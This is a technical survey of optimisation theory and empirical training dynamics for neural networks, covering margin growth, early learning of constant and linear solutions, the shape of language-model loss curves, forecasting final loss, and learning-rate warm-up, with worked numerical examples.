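The exponential and logistic losses have no minimum at finite weights. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction, θ/‖θ‖, can converge.

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^ℓ. A ReLU network with ℓ layers and no biases has this property. Let zᵢ = yᵢh(xᵢ), which is positive if the network classifies sample i correctly, and let S be the sum of e^(−zᵢ) over the n training samples. Lyu and Li assume that training has brought S below 1, or equivalently the average loss below 1/n.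 Each term is then below 1, so each zᵢ is positive and the network classifies every training sample correctly.

Their bound on the gradient follows from the scaling property, which implies ⟨∇zᵢ, θ⟩ = ℓzᵢ. Hence

−⟨∇S, θ⟩ = ℓ Σᵢ e^(−zᵢ) zᵢ ≥ ℓ S log(1/S).

The inequality holds because no term e^(−zᵢ) exceeds S, so every zᵢ is at least log(1/S). An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and therefore

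‖∇S‖ ≥ ℓ S log(1/S)/‖θ‖.

The analysis requires S to be below 1 because the right-hand side is positive only then. The argument does not depend on the width, the data or the initialisation. It uses only the gradient's component along θ, so the progress it guarantees comes from scaling up a network that already classifies correctly.

The threshold is hard to reach. With 1,000 samples, the average exponential loss must be below 0.001, which requires outputs of about 6.9 if they are all equal. Wang and Ma's early-stage proofs cover training only until an output may have reached 1, where the exponential loss is still 0.37, so their guarantee ends long before the late-phase one begins.

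The normalised margin is the smallest zᵢ divided by ‖θ‖^ℓ, which removes the effect of scale. Lyu and Li replace the smallest zᵢ with log(1/S), which differs from it by at most log n, and prove that this smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow once S is below 1. When the weights grow, log(1/S) increases by at least as large a factor as ‖θ‖^ℓ, so growth alone doesn't reduce the smoothed margin. Any change in their direction under gradient flow lowers the loss without increasing ‖θ‖, so it increases the smoothed margin.

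As the training time T increases, S then falls like 1/(T(log T)^(2−2/ℓ)), and ‖θ‖ grows like (log T)^(1/ℓ). For a two-layer network (ℓ = 2), extending training from T = 1,000 to T = 1,000,000 lengthens the weight vector by only about 41 per cent.

Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to zᵢ ≥ 1 for every sample. Lyu and Li prove that any limit of the direction, after rescaling, satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of this problem, which are the counterpart of a zero gradient for problems with constraints. An optimum must satisfy these conditions, but in a non-convex problem other points can satisfy them too.

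The result does not establish that the direction converges, and Lyu and Li construct a smooth function with the same scaling property for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the direction does converge under gradient flow for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, because the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The normalised margin of every sample also converges. They describe their setting as "late training" and suggest using another analysis, such as lazy-regime theory, to show that the loss first falls below the threshold.

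In the two-weight model, the outcome depends heavily on the choice of loss. With the exponential loss e^(−uv), a run from (2, 0.01) starts at a loss of 0.98, already below 1. The difference u² − v² stays near 4 while uv grows without limit, so u/v tends to 1 and the direction converges to that of (1, 1), which has the largest margin. The initial imbalance between the weights eventually disappears from the direction, but their sign remains, since a start at (−2, −0.01) leads to the opposite direction. With the squared error, the start at (2, 0.01) led to (2.06, 0.49), where the weights are still unequal.

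The limit can be too distant to matter in practice. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate of 0.01, and its normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Early-phase analyses | Late-phase analyses |
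|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Random weights of a stated scale, usually with strong conditions on the data | Loss below a threshold, or weights close to a minimum |
| Quantity tracked | Directions of the neurons, the samples that activate them, overlap with the target | Loss, distance to a minimum, normalised margin |
| Source of progress | Neurons turn towards directions that the data favour | The gradient stays large relative to the loss |
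| Conclusion | A limited fall in the loss, escape from a plateau, or useful features | A rate of convergence, and sometimes properties of the limit |
| Left unexplained | Whether the loss continues to zero, and at which solution | How long training takes to reach the threshold, and which of the possible limits it approaches |

### A complete run on separated data

Wang and Ma also prove two theorems that cover training from the random start to zero loss. They keep the binary theorem's separation and pull conditions and its tiny incoming weights, but replace the squared error with an exponential-type loss. With this loss, the arrangement of neurons after the first step lasts for the rest of training, and the network classifies every sample correctly from then on.

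If training changes only the incoming weights, this arrangement gives

‖∇f‖ ≥ √V · f

at every step after the first, where V is a constant that depends on the width and on the inner products within classes. The bound has the form of a late-phase bound, but it does not require the loss to be below 1/n first.

The curvature of the loss is at most proportional to the loss itself, so the step size can grow as the loss falls. Wang and Ma set the step size to c/f, where f is the loss and c ≤ ½, so it can be as large as 500,000 when the loss reaches one millionth. They show that every step then removes at least a fraction Vc/2 of the loss. This geometric rate depends on the growing step size. With a constant step size, the same gradient bound gives only a 1/t rate.

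V is at most 1/32, so the guaranteed reduction per step is at most 1/128 of the current loss. At that rate, reducing the loss from 1 to 1/n takes nearly 900 steps for n = 1,000 samples. If some inputs within a class are orthogonal, V is only about 1/(16n), and the bound rises to about 440,000 steps.

Wang and Ma's formula for V also allows a larger value, based on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products within each class, but that value is missing a factor of 1/n. For the dataset of 500 orthogonal vectors and their negatives, it gives a lower bound of about 0.03f² on the squared gradient in a wide network, but the actual squared gradient at the start is 0.0005f².

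The theorem for training both layers gives a much weaker guarantee for the middle of training. It guarantees that the loss eventually falls like 1/tʳ for any chosen r, but in an intermediate stretch before that, it only guarantees a decline like t^(−Vc/2). Because c is below 1/8, Vc/2 is below 1/512. The stretch ends after (n log 2)^(2/(Vc)) iterations, when the bound has fallen to roughly 1/n. For 1,000 samples, this is more than 10¹⁴⁵⁰ iterations. Real training is presumably far faster. The theorem connects the two phases logically, but it gives no useful estimate of the time between them.

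### When most of the work lies in the middle

When the two classes are separated, the first step already yields a correct classifier, so little is left to learn in the middle of training. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* studies classes that are hard to tell apart. All the positive samples are copies of one unit vector x₊, and all the negative samples are copies of another, x₋, with a small angle Δ between them. There are p times as many positive samples as negative ones, where p cos Δ > 1.

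Gradient flow trains only the incoming weights, on the exponential loss. The outgoing weights are fixed at ±κ₂/√m, and the incoming weight vectors start at the much smaller length κ₁/√m. Wang and Ma prove that training then has four phases:

1. **Condensation.** By time 10√(κ₁/κ₂), the surviving neurons with positive outgoing weights point nearly along the label-weighted average of the inputs. The surviving neurons with negative outgoing weights are nearly perpendicular to x₊. All other neurons are inactive on both inputs and never move again.
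2. **Accuracy plateau.** The network labels everything as positive, so its accuracy is p/(1 + p). This lasts until a time of order p/(κ₂²Δ²), when the accuracy jumps to 100 per cent.
3. **Deactivation.** The positive neurons switch off on x₋, which leaves each class with its own neurons.
4. **Reactivation.** The negative neurons switch on for x₊. No neuron switches after that, and the loss falls like 1/t.

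In one of their simulations, p is 4 and Δ is 12 degrees, so the plateau is at 80 per cent accuracy. The positive neurons respond almost equally to the two inputs, so the network's outputs for both are nearly the same. The best constant output has a loss of 2√p/(1 + p), or 0.8 here, compared with 1 for an output of zero. To get substantially below 0.8, the network must use the small difference between the inputs. Halving the angle makes the plateau about four times as long. The order of its length does not depend on κ₁, unlike that of the plateaus caused by small initial weights.

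The final direction depends on the random start through α, the number of surviving negative neurons divided by the number of surviving positive ones. The negative neurons end up pointing along

(1 + (1 − cos Δ)/α) x₋ − x₊.

The theorem places α between about 0.26 and 0.98. At 12 degrees, this allows final directions from about 75 to 90 degrees away from x₊. α is fixed by the end of the first phase, long before the network can separate the classes. But a neuron's survival depends almost entirely on its own initial direction, so the random initialisation largely determines which neurons survive. α should also vary little between random starts of a very wide network, because it is a ratio of counts over many neurons.

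The limit satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem, as the late-phase theorems imply, but Wang and Ma prove that it is not even a local optimum of that problem. In this example, late-phase theory correctly describes the kind of point that training approaches, but identifying the exact point requires knowing how the neurons evolved earlier in training.

### A subspace at the start, exact directions at the end

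The one-step analyses of feature learning usually freeze the first layer after its first step or two. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, train it again at the end and show that it goes on to learn more precise features. Their teacher is a ReLU network whose neurons lie in a subspace of r dimensions, with a quadratic part that covers the whole subspace. Their student learns in three stages:

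1. One large gradient step, as in Damian and colleagues' procedure, moves the neurons close to the target subspace. In a wide enough network, at least one neuron is then within a small angle ε₀ of each teacher neuron.
2. A convex optimisation problem adjusts the sizes of the neurons while their directions stay fixed.
3. Gradient descent trains both layers, with weight decay that is halved from one epoch to the next.

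In the limit, every student neuron either points exactly along a teacher neuron or has shrunk to zero. A frozen first layer could not achieve this, so it would have to approximate the target with random directions inside the subspace, which takes (1/ε)^O(r) neurons to reach error ε. In Zhou and Ge's result, the required width depends only on the teacher, however small the final error.

The third stage must overcome the difficulty that Safran and colleagues identified, and weight decay helps in two ways. When a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size, the penalty is proportional to the product of the two sizes. Summed over the two tilted students, this product rises from 1 to about 1 + 2ε², while the squared error is of order ε³, so for small ε the penalty pulls the students back to the common direction much more strongly than the error does. Weight decay also shrinks pairs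 of neurons whose outputs cancel because their outgoing weights have opposite signs.

Zhou and Ge prove that, with weight decay λ, the squared gradient is at least of order ζ⁴/λ², where ζ is the gap between the current penalised loss and its lowest possible value for a network of any width. The bound holds while ζ is between about λ² and λ^(9/5). It is weaker than the PL condition, but it rules out getting stuck within that range. Since the penalty shifts the minimum away from the teacher, λ has to decrease towards zero. The proof's limit on the step size shrinks like λ¹², so halving λ divides the limit by 4,096.

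*Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models* (Zhou, 2024) shows that gradient descent recovers the teacher without weight decay if it starts from a low enough loss and all the outgoing weights are positive.

The convex second stage replaces the middle of ordinary training and does not explain it. Zhou and Ge state that the convergence of joint training between the early and final stages is still an open problem. They also don't settle whether the intermediate steps make a separate contribution to feature learning.

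In *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025) try to cover more of the middle of training with gradient descent alone. Their teacher is a sum of k orthogonal ReLU neurons of equal length, and their student starts with very small weights. They divide training into three phases. Each student neuron first aligns with one teacher neuron, then grows along it. In the final phase, the loss falls like 1/T³, the same rate as in the two-student example.

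The theorem assumes "weak recovery" at the start, meaning that each student neuron has a clear overlap with exactly one teacher neuron and is nearly perpendicular to all the others. In high dimensions, a randomly initialized student neuron has only a tiny overlap with every teacher neuron, so some earlier process would have to produce weak recovery. Zhu and colleagues call the analysis of the entire dynamics an open problem.

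The alignment phase is also hard to reconcile with the paper's gradient formula when there is more than one teacher neuron. The formula implies that, while the students are small, each teacher neuron v pulls a student by (½ − φ/(2π))v, where φ is the angle between them in radians. If two teacher neurons are perpendicular, a student that already points along the first is still pulled by a quarter of the second, which turns it away from the first. Students that start with small weights should therefore turn towards a mixture of the teacher neurons before they can separate. Zhou and Ge avoid this shared pull by subtracting the linear part of the labels before the first step.

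## What real networks learn first, and how fast their loss falls

The theorems so far mostly concern two-layer networks with artificial inputs. In deep networks trained on images and text, most of the drop in loss also comes early. The networks learn mostly simple things in that time. They first learn an answer that ignores the input, then something close to a linear function or, in language models, the statistics of short word sequences.

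### The first 4,000 iterations of an image classifier

Frankle and colleagues recorded the start of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in five runs with different random seeds. The large gradients of the first ten iterations changed the sign of many weights. The gradient then shrank to its smallest size at about iteration 200 and rose to a stable level by iteration 500. After that, the weights kept changing in the same way, but more and more slowly. Only nine per cent of them changed sign between iterations 500 and 2,000.

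Accuracy on new images reached 55 per cent after the first epoch (400 iterations), nearly 80 per cent after five epochs (2,000 iterations), and 91.5 per cent by the end of training. Guessing would give 10 per cent, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The first epoch therefore produced 55 per cent of the total gain over guessing, and the first five epochs produced about 86 per cent.

The gradient was largest in the first ten iterations, but accuracy rose fastest in the next few hundred, when the gradient was near its minimum. This is consistent with the descent inequality, which concerns the loss, because a step can lower the loss a lot without changing which class gets the highest score.

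### A constant answer comes first

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that many networks first learn the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction that ignores the input. For squared error, this is the average label, and for cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each class.

How much of the early drop the optimal constant solution explains depends on the task and the loss. With ten equally common classes and cross-entropy, this solution gives every class a probability of one tenth. Its loss is ln 10, or 2.30, the same as that of a network whose outputs are all zero, so it explains none of ResNet-20's rise in accuracy. With the squared error and one-hot labels, it lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.45. In Wang and Ma's multi-class theorem, raising every output could account for the whole guaranteed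 fall.

Rubruck and colleagues explain the order of learning with two-layer linear networks that start from small weights. Under suitable conditions on the data, such a network learns separate patterns. A pattern of strength s grows in proportion to e^(2st), where t is the training time, until it levels off at its final size. A bias term in the first layer acts like an extra input that always equals 1. All samples share this input, which strengthens the constant pattern even if the bias itself starts at zero.

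This example uses eight inputs that have nothing in common. Each input has one label that it shares with three others, one that it shares with a single other input, and one of its own. For each pattern, the table gives its strength in a network with a first-layer bias and the training time it takes to grow from an initial size of 0.001 to half its final size.

| Pattern | Strength s | Half learned at time |
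|---|---|---|
| Average label, the same for all inputs | 0.99 | 3.4 |
| Difference between the two groups of four | 0.33 | 11.9 |
| Differences between pairs within a group | 0.22 | 17.2 |
| Differences within a pair | 0.125 | 27.6 |

Between about t = 5 and t = 8, the network gives almost the same output for every input. The loss has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.06 and stays there until the outputs for the two groups start to differ. Without the bias, the constant pattern and the difference between the groups both have a strength of only 0.33, so the network learns them together and never passes through the optimal constant solution.

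A bias in the output layer changes sooner. Its gradient is the average error, with no small weight multiplying it, so it covers 95 per cent of the distance to the average label by t = 3, however small the other weights are. The network therefore reaches the loss of the optimal constant solution almost at once, and the plateau caused by a small initialisation begins at that loss.

Convolutional networks behave similarly. Rubruck and colleagues trained them on a hierarchical task like the one above, with handwritten digits as the inputs. The outputs first approached the average label and only later differed between digits. This happened even in networks without bias terms, because digit images share a component that can act as the constant input. The effect disappeared when the researchers placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped.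 CIFAR-10 photographs also have a strong shared component, so removing the bias terms from an ordinary image classifier would probably not remove this first stage.

### A nearly linear function comes next

A constant is the simplest linear function, and the rest of the linear part often follows. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, prove that a two-layer network and a suitable linear model, trained with the same step size, make nearly the same predictions for the first

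c · d log d / η

iterations, where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. The factor d appears because their network divides its inputs by √d, which makes the gradients small. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in all directions, this is long enough for the linear model to get close to its optimum.

The version of the theorem for training the first layer has these conditions:

- The inputs average to zero, no direction has much more variance than the rest, and the coordinates are independent up to a linear transformation.
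- The number of samples and the width are both at least of order d^(1+α), for some α between 0 and ¼.
- The initial weights have ordinary size, and the neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero.
- The labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary.

The reason lies in the Gram matrix, which determines how a gradient step on one sample changes the output on another. If two inputs have an angle with cosine ρ between them, a random ReLU neuron is active on both with probability of about ¼ + ρ/(2π). For inputs of length √d, the corresponding entry of the Gram matrix is then about

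ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π).

In high dimensions, ρ is typically about 1/√d, so the first term, which is the Gram matrix of a linear model, dominates. The second term averages about 1/(2πd) for every pair of samples, which acts like a bias. The parts of the matrix that would let the network fit curved functions or individual samples are weaker by a power of d, so the network takes longer to fit those.

Hu and colleagues trained a network with 256 neurons on 20,000 samples with 50 input dimensions. Its loss was indistinguishable from the linear model's for about 1,000 steps. By then the linear model had reached its optimum, and only the network continued to improve. They also trained two networks with four hidden layers, one of them convolutional, to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The test losses again matched the linear model's for about 1,000 steps, after which the networks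 began to reduce the error that the linear model leaves. The theorem does not cover real images, which vary far more in some directions than in others, so the evidence for them is experimental.

A network can make little progress during a linear phase. The theorem also covers labels that have no linear relation to the input. On these, both models learn next to nothing during the whole period, which is another way training can begin with a plateau. The result also depends on initial weights of ordinary size. With the tiny incoming weights in Wang and Ma's binary theorem, a single step changes which neurons are active on which samples, so the initial Gram matrix no longer describes later training.

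### Word frequencies, then longer contexts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The optimal constant solution for this task is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text, whatever the context.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, find that language models do learn these frequencies first. They examined more than 1,400 saved states of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, some of which use the Mamba or RWKV architecture instead of a transformer. They compared the probabilities each state gave to words in ordinary sentences with estimates based on counts in the training text. The simplest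 estimate was the word's frequency, and the others took into account the one to four words before it. In all the models, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with estimates based on longer and longer sequences.

They also predicted the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the point where frequency mattered most, these explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The figure then fell as the models began to use other information, but it stayed at or above 50 per cent even in the largest ones. Larger models also moved further from word frequency than smaller ones.

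A model can still give the constant answer after it has learned to use context. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for this answer in the output matrix, which converts a model's final internal state into a score for each token. In trained models, a single direction of the internal state produces scores that closely reproduce the token frequencies. This direction is absent at initialisation. It emerged within a few hundred steps in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When the context gives little information, the trained models' internal states lie further along this direction, so the models fall back on the first thing they learned.

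### Where the loss curve bends

After its rapid start, a language model's loss falls much more slowly. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call the change loss deceleration. If both the loss and the number of steps are on logarithmic scales, the loss curve looks like two straight lines joined by a bend. Each line is a power law, so the whole curve is a broken power law. After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

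L_d · (t_d/T)^r,

where t_d is the step at which the two lines cross, L_d is the loss at the crossing, and r is the rate of improvement afterwards.

Mircea and colleagues trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters and also fitted the curves of two larger models from the OLMo family. The last column of the table is based on an assumed starting loss of 10.83, the loss of a model that gives all tokens equal probability.

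| Parameters | Step of the break | Loss at the crossing | Rate r afterwards | Final loss | Share of the total drop made by the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 | 98% |
| 37M | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.016 | 3.40 | 97% |
| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 | 97% |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 | 97% |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.025 | 2.87 | 97% |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 | 96% |
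| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 | 95% |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 | 93% |

Doubling the number of steps lowers OLMo-7B's loss by about 18 per cent before the break and by less than 4 per cent after it. For the 14M model, the figures are 11 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The smallest model makes the highest share of its progress early because it improves so little later, so a high share does not indicate a good model.

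The fit assumes that the loss could reach zero. No model can predict text perfectly, and a single power law that levels off at a positive value would also flatten on a logarithmic plot, though more gradually. The unpredictability of the text cannot fully explain the bends, because it is the same for every model and the curves bend at losses from 4.05 to 2.64. But each model might be approaching a limit set by its own size.

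**Opposed gradients.** Mircea and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call zero-sum learning, where an update that improves the prediction of some tokens makes others worse. Suppose the loss falls by 1.05 on half the tokens and rises by 0.95 on the other half. The average size of the change is 1, but the average loss falls by only 0.05, so 95 per cent of the change cancels out.

In their measurements, the cancelled part rose from about 50 to 95 per cent around the break, which alone makes progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes also fell, from 0.75 to 0.5, but this slows progress only by a factor of 1.5. The gradients of individual tokens also came to oppose one another almost completely. Wang and Ma's proof, by contrast, depends on the samples' contributions to the squared gradient never cancelling.

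These measurements show how the slowdown happens, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. At any minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual tokens add up to zero, even if most of them are large. Strong opposition between these gradients would therefore also appear if a model were simply approaching the lowest loss it can reach. The measurements cover only the six smaller models, because the developers of the OLMo models had saved too few early states.

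Larger models have lower loss almost from the start. At step 32, the 472M model's loss was already about 1.4 below the 14M model's, and at step 8,192 it was about 0.96 below. Mircea and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage at the break already existed by step 32, and they attribute it to the larger models' larger initial gradients. However, the two gaps may have different causes. At step 32 the models are probably still learning token frequencies, which even the smallest model soon learns, while the later gap must come from the use of context.

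### A worked example with OLMo-7B

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) gives the details needed to work out how early this model's loss fell. Its vocabulary has 50,280 tokens. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the whole run of 2.46 trillion tokens took about 586,500 steps.

A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 50,280 = 10.83. The calculation is then short:

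- The total drop is 10.83 − 2.03 = 8.80.
- The drop down to the crossing is 10.83 − 2.64 = 8.19, or 93 per cent of the total.
- The break comes after 4,600 of 586,500 steps, or 0.8 per cent of the run.

The share is slightly too high, because the actual curve bends gradually and passes above the point where the lines cross. The fitted curve is at about 2.96 at step 4,600, which lowers the share to 89 per cent. The break also falls just before the end of the 5,000-step warm-up, so the model made this progress before the step size reached its full value.

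Much of this drop does not require context. By Zipf's law, a common approximation for word frequencies, the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With a vocabulary of this size, a model that always predicts these frequencies, which is the optimal constant solution, has a loss of about 7.57. Reaching that loss would account for 3.26 of the total drop of 8.80, or 37 per cent. The fitted curve passes 7.57 at around step 100.

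However, the broken power law cannot describe the very beginning of training. Extended back to step 1, its first line gives a loss of about 27, and it doesn't fall to 10.83 until about step 28.

### Why a lower loss is not the same as more ability

A model can learn a skill with little change in its loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens do not depend on that skill. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a problem the model cannot yet solve, and training raises the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 90 per cent. The average loss then falls by (ln 90)/100, or 0.045, which is about half a per cent of OLMo-7B's total drop.

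The final losses of the two OLMo models differ by only 0.37, or four per cent of the larger model's total drop, but the larger model scores much higher on tests. On the eight main tests used by Groeneveld and colleagues, the 1B model averaged 60.4 per cent and the 7B model 69.3. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, they scored 62.5 and 76.4. Michaelov and colleagues likewise find that models start to do well on standard tests only after the stage in which their predictions follow short word sequences.

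An ability can get worse while the loss improves. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", for example, the next word should be Mary. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 to 2.68. But at step 2,000 it gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in only 32 per cent of the sentences, compared with about 50 per cent at the start of training. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100 per cent. The same dip appeared in all nine further training runs, which varied the random seed, the data order or the initial weights.

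This happened because two parts of the solution developed at different times. Some components had already learned to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, which favoured the name that appeared twice, but the component that later suppresses the repeated name was still almost inactive. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted that component's final weights into the early models, the models gained 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that full training brings, depending on their size. Copying probably helps to predict ordinary text, which would explain why the average loss kept falling.

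### Predicting the final loss from the early curve

The formula for loss deceleration gives only a rough prediction of the final loss from the loss at the break, because the later rate r is still unknown at that point. If OLMo-7B had continued at the 1B model's rate, its final loss would have been 2.24 instead of about 2.04. This error is two per cent of the total drop, but a third of the drop that remains after the crossing.

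*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods predict the rest of a training run from its first 20 per cent. It used 682 real runs and a skill score on which 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value. On pretraining runs, the language model Claude Opus 5, which also saw the run's settings and code, scored 0.70. The best pure curve-fitting method, LC-PFN, scored 0.66. When the methods saw only the first 10 per cent, the best language models still scored above 0.5 on a mixed subset of runs, but LC-PFN fell to 0.18. At 5 per cent, LC-PFN's errors were more than twice those from repeating the value observed at 20 per cent.

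These forecasts rely on much more than the first iterations. For a run as long as OLMo-7B's, 20 per cent is about 117,000 steps, 25 times as many as it took to reach the break, and even 5 per cent is more than six times as many. The forecasting methods therefore use data from a long stretch of the slow decline they have to extend, and their success is weak evidence of what the initial drop alone can predict.

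The current ranking of several runs is also an unreliable guide to their final ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways to choose which runs in a group of related pretraining runs to continue after 20 per cent of training. The first was to continue only the run that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol forecast would finish best. On average, that run's final loss was above the group's best by no more than one per cent of the gap between the group's best and worst. The second, continuing the runs with the lowest current loss, did as well only when a quarter or half of the runs continued, depending on where the runs came from.

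Forecasts were worse for other kinds of training. On reinforcement learning runs, where the curve shows a noisy reward instead of a loss, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted that a run would fail.

An early loss curve also contains no information about changes made later in training. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, half of which stopped updating part of their weights after the first 20 per cent of training. Among pairs in which only one run had this change, choosing the run with the lower loss at the 20 per cent mark picked the eventual winner 46 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were also given a description of the change, were right about all 36 pairs.

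## Curvature in the first steps and the size of step it allows

Nearly 90 per cent of OLMo-7B's drop in loss occurred during warm-up, the start of training, when the step size rises from near zero to its full value. Training for most large networks begins with warm-up because a step size that works well later can make the first iterations unstable. The largest stable step size depends on the curvature of the loss, which can change quickly at the start.

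### The stability limit

Near a minimum, as near a saddle point, a gradient step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature S by 1 − ηS. The displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/S. With a larger step, the displacement changes sign at every iteration and grows. The direction of largest curvature sets the strictest limit, so the limit for the whole network is 2 divided by the sharpness. The descent inequality gives a matching limit, since the decrease it guarantees falls to zero at η = 2/L.

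In the two-weight example, the Hessian of (1 − uv)² has diagonal entries 2v² and 2u², and both off-diagonal entries are 4uv − 2. At u = v = s, its eigenvalues are 6s² − 2 along u = v and 2 − 2s² along u = −v.

| s² | Loss | Curvature along u = v | Curvature along u = −v | Sharpness S | Limit 2/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
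| 0.75 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 64 | 52 | −16 | 52 | 0.04 |

In a run from (0.01, 0.01), the sharpness first halves and then quadruples, so the limit on the step size is strictest at the minimum, and taking small first steps doesn't help. For a run from (3, 3), the limit is strictest at the start.

The limit is local, and exceeding it does not always cause divergence. The earlier run from (3.5, 3.5) converged with η = 0.05, although 2/S was only 0.028 at its start.

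### A curvature bound that falls with the loss

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that the curvature satisfies

‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(f(θ) − f*),

where the left-hand side is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value and f* is the lowest possible loss. As the loss falls, the bound on the curvature falls too, and a larger step becomes safe. Wang and Ma's growing step size for exponential-type losses relied on a special case of this, with H₀ = 0.

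The condition does not hold for every network. In the two-weight example, the loss at (u, 0) is 1 no matter how large u is, but the curvature there is at least 2u². Alimisis and colleagues therefore restrict the weights. For deep linear networks, they require balanced layers, a property that gradient flow preserves. For two-layer networks with cross-entropy and for a simplified transformer, they add a penalty on large weights.

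Their analysis uses the step size

ηₖ = 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁(f(θₖ) − f*)).

The table shows how it grows if H₀ = 1 and H₁ = 9.

| Remaining loss | Bound on the curvature | 2 / bound | Step size ηₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.83 | 0.085 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.100 |

The function (cosh 3x − 1)/9 has a curvature of exactly 1 + 9f, so it meets this condition with equality. Near its minimum, any step below 2 is stable. From a start with a loss of 100, however, a fixed step must be below 0.017, or every iteration moves further from the minimum. If the full loss also has a direction of weak curvature, a fixed step that small makes very slow progress along it. The growing step takes about 120 iterations to bring the loss from 100 to 0.1, and from then on it is larger than any fixed step that is safe from that start.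 From a start with a loss of 1, a fixed step of up to 0.6 is safe, while the formula's conservative constants keep the growing step at or below 0.1.

The general theorems compare an upper bound for the growing step with a lower bound for fixed steps. Let Δ be the remaining loss at the start and ε the target accuracy. Under the PL condition with constant μ, the growing step needs at most

(40H₁/μ)Δ + (20H₀/μ) log(H₀/(2H₁ε))

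iterations. For a fixed step, some loss in the class requires at least

(H₁/(4μ)) · Δ/(log Δ + 1) · log(Δ/ε).

With a fixed step, the high early curvature slows every later iteration, so H₁Δ multiplies log(1/ε), whereas with the growing step it only adds a fixed number of iterations. The growing step is faster at high accuracy if H₁Δ is much larger than H₀. But the constants are so loose that for H₀ = 1, H₁ = 9 and Δ = 100, the two bounds cross only at an accuracy of about 10⁻⁷⁷⁰. For general non-convex losses, the upper bound improves by at most a constant factor.

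Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, independently studied a broader condition, in which the curvature bound grows with a power ρ of the remaining loss. They find that, for convex losses, the error after T iterations can be smaller with a growing step size than with a fixed one, by a factor of up to order T. Their lower bound, for ρ = 1, covers every schedule whose step size never increases, so it also applies to schedules that start with a large step and decay it.

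Their experiment with a real network shows little benefit from warm-up. A ResNet-18 reached 85.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the theoretical schedule, 85.8 with linear warm-up and 85.6 with no warm-up, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points. But all three schedules had the same peak step size, so the experiment could not test whether warm-up makes a larger peak possible.

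### Curvature at the start of real training

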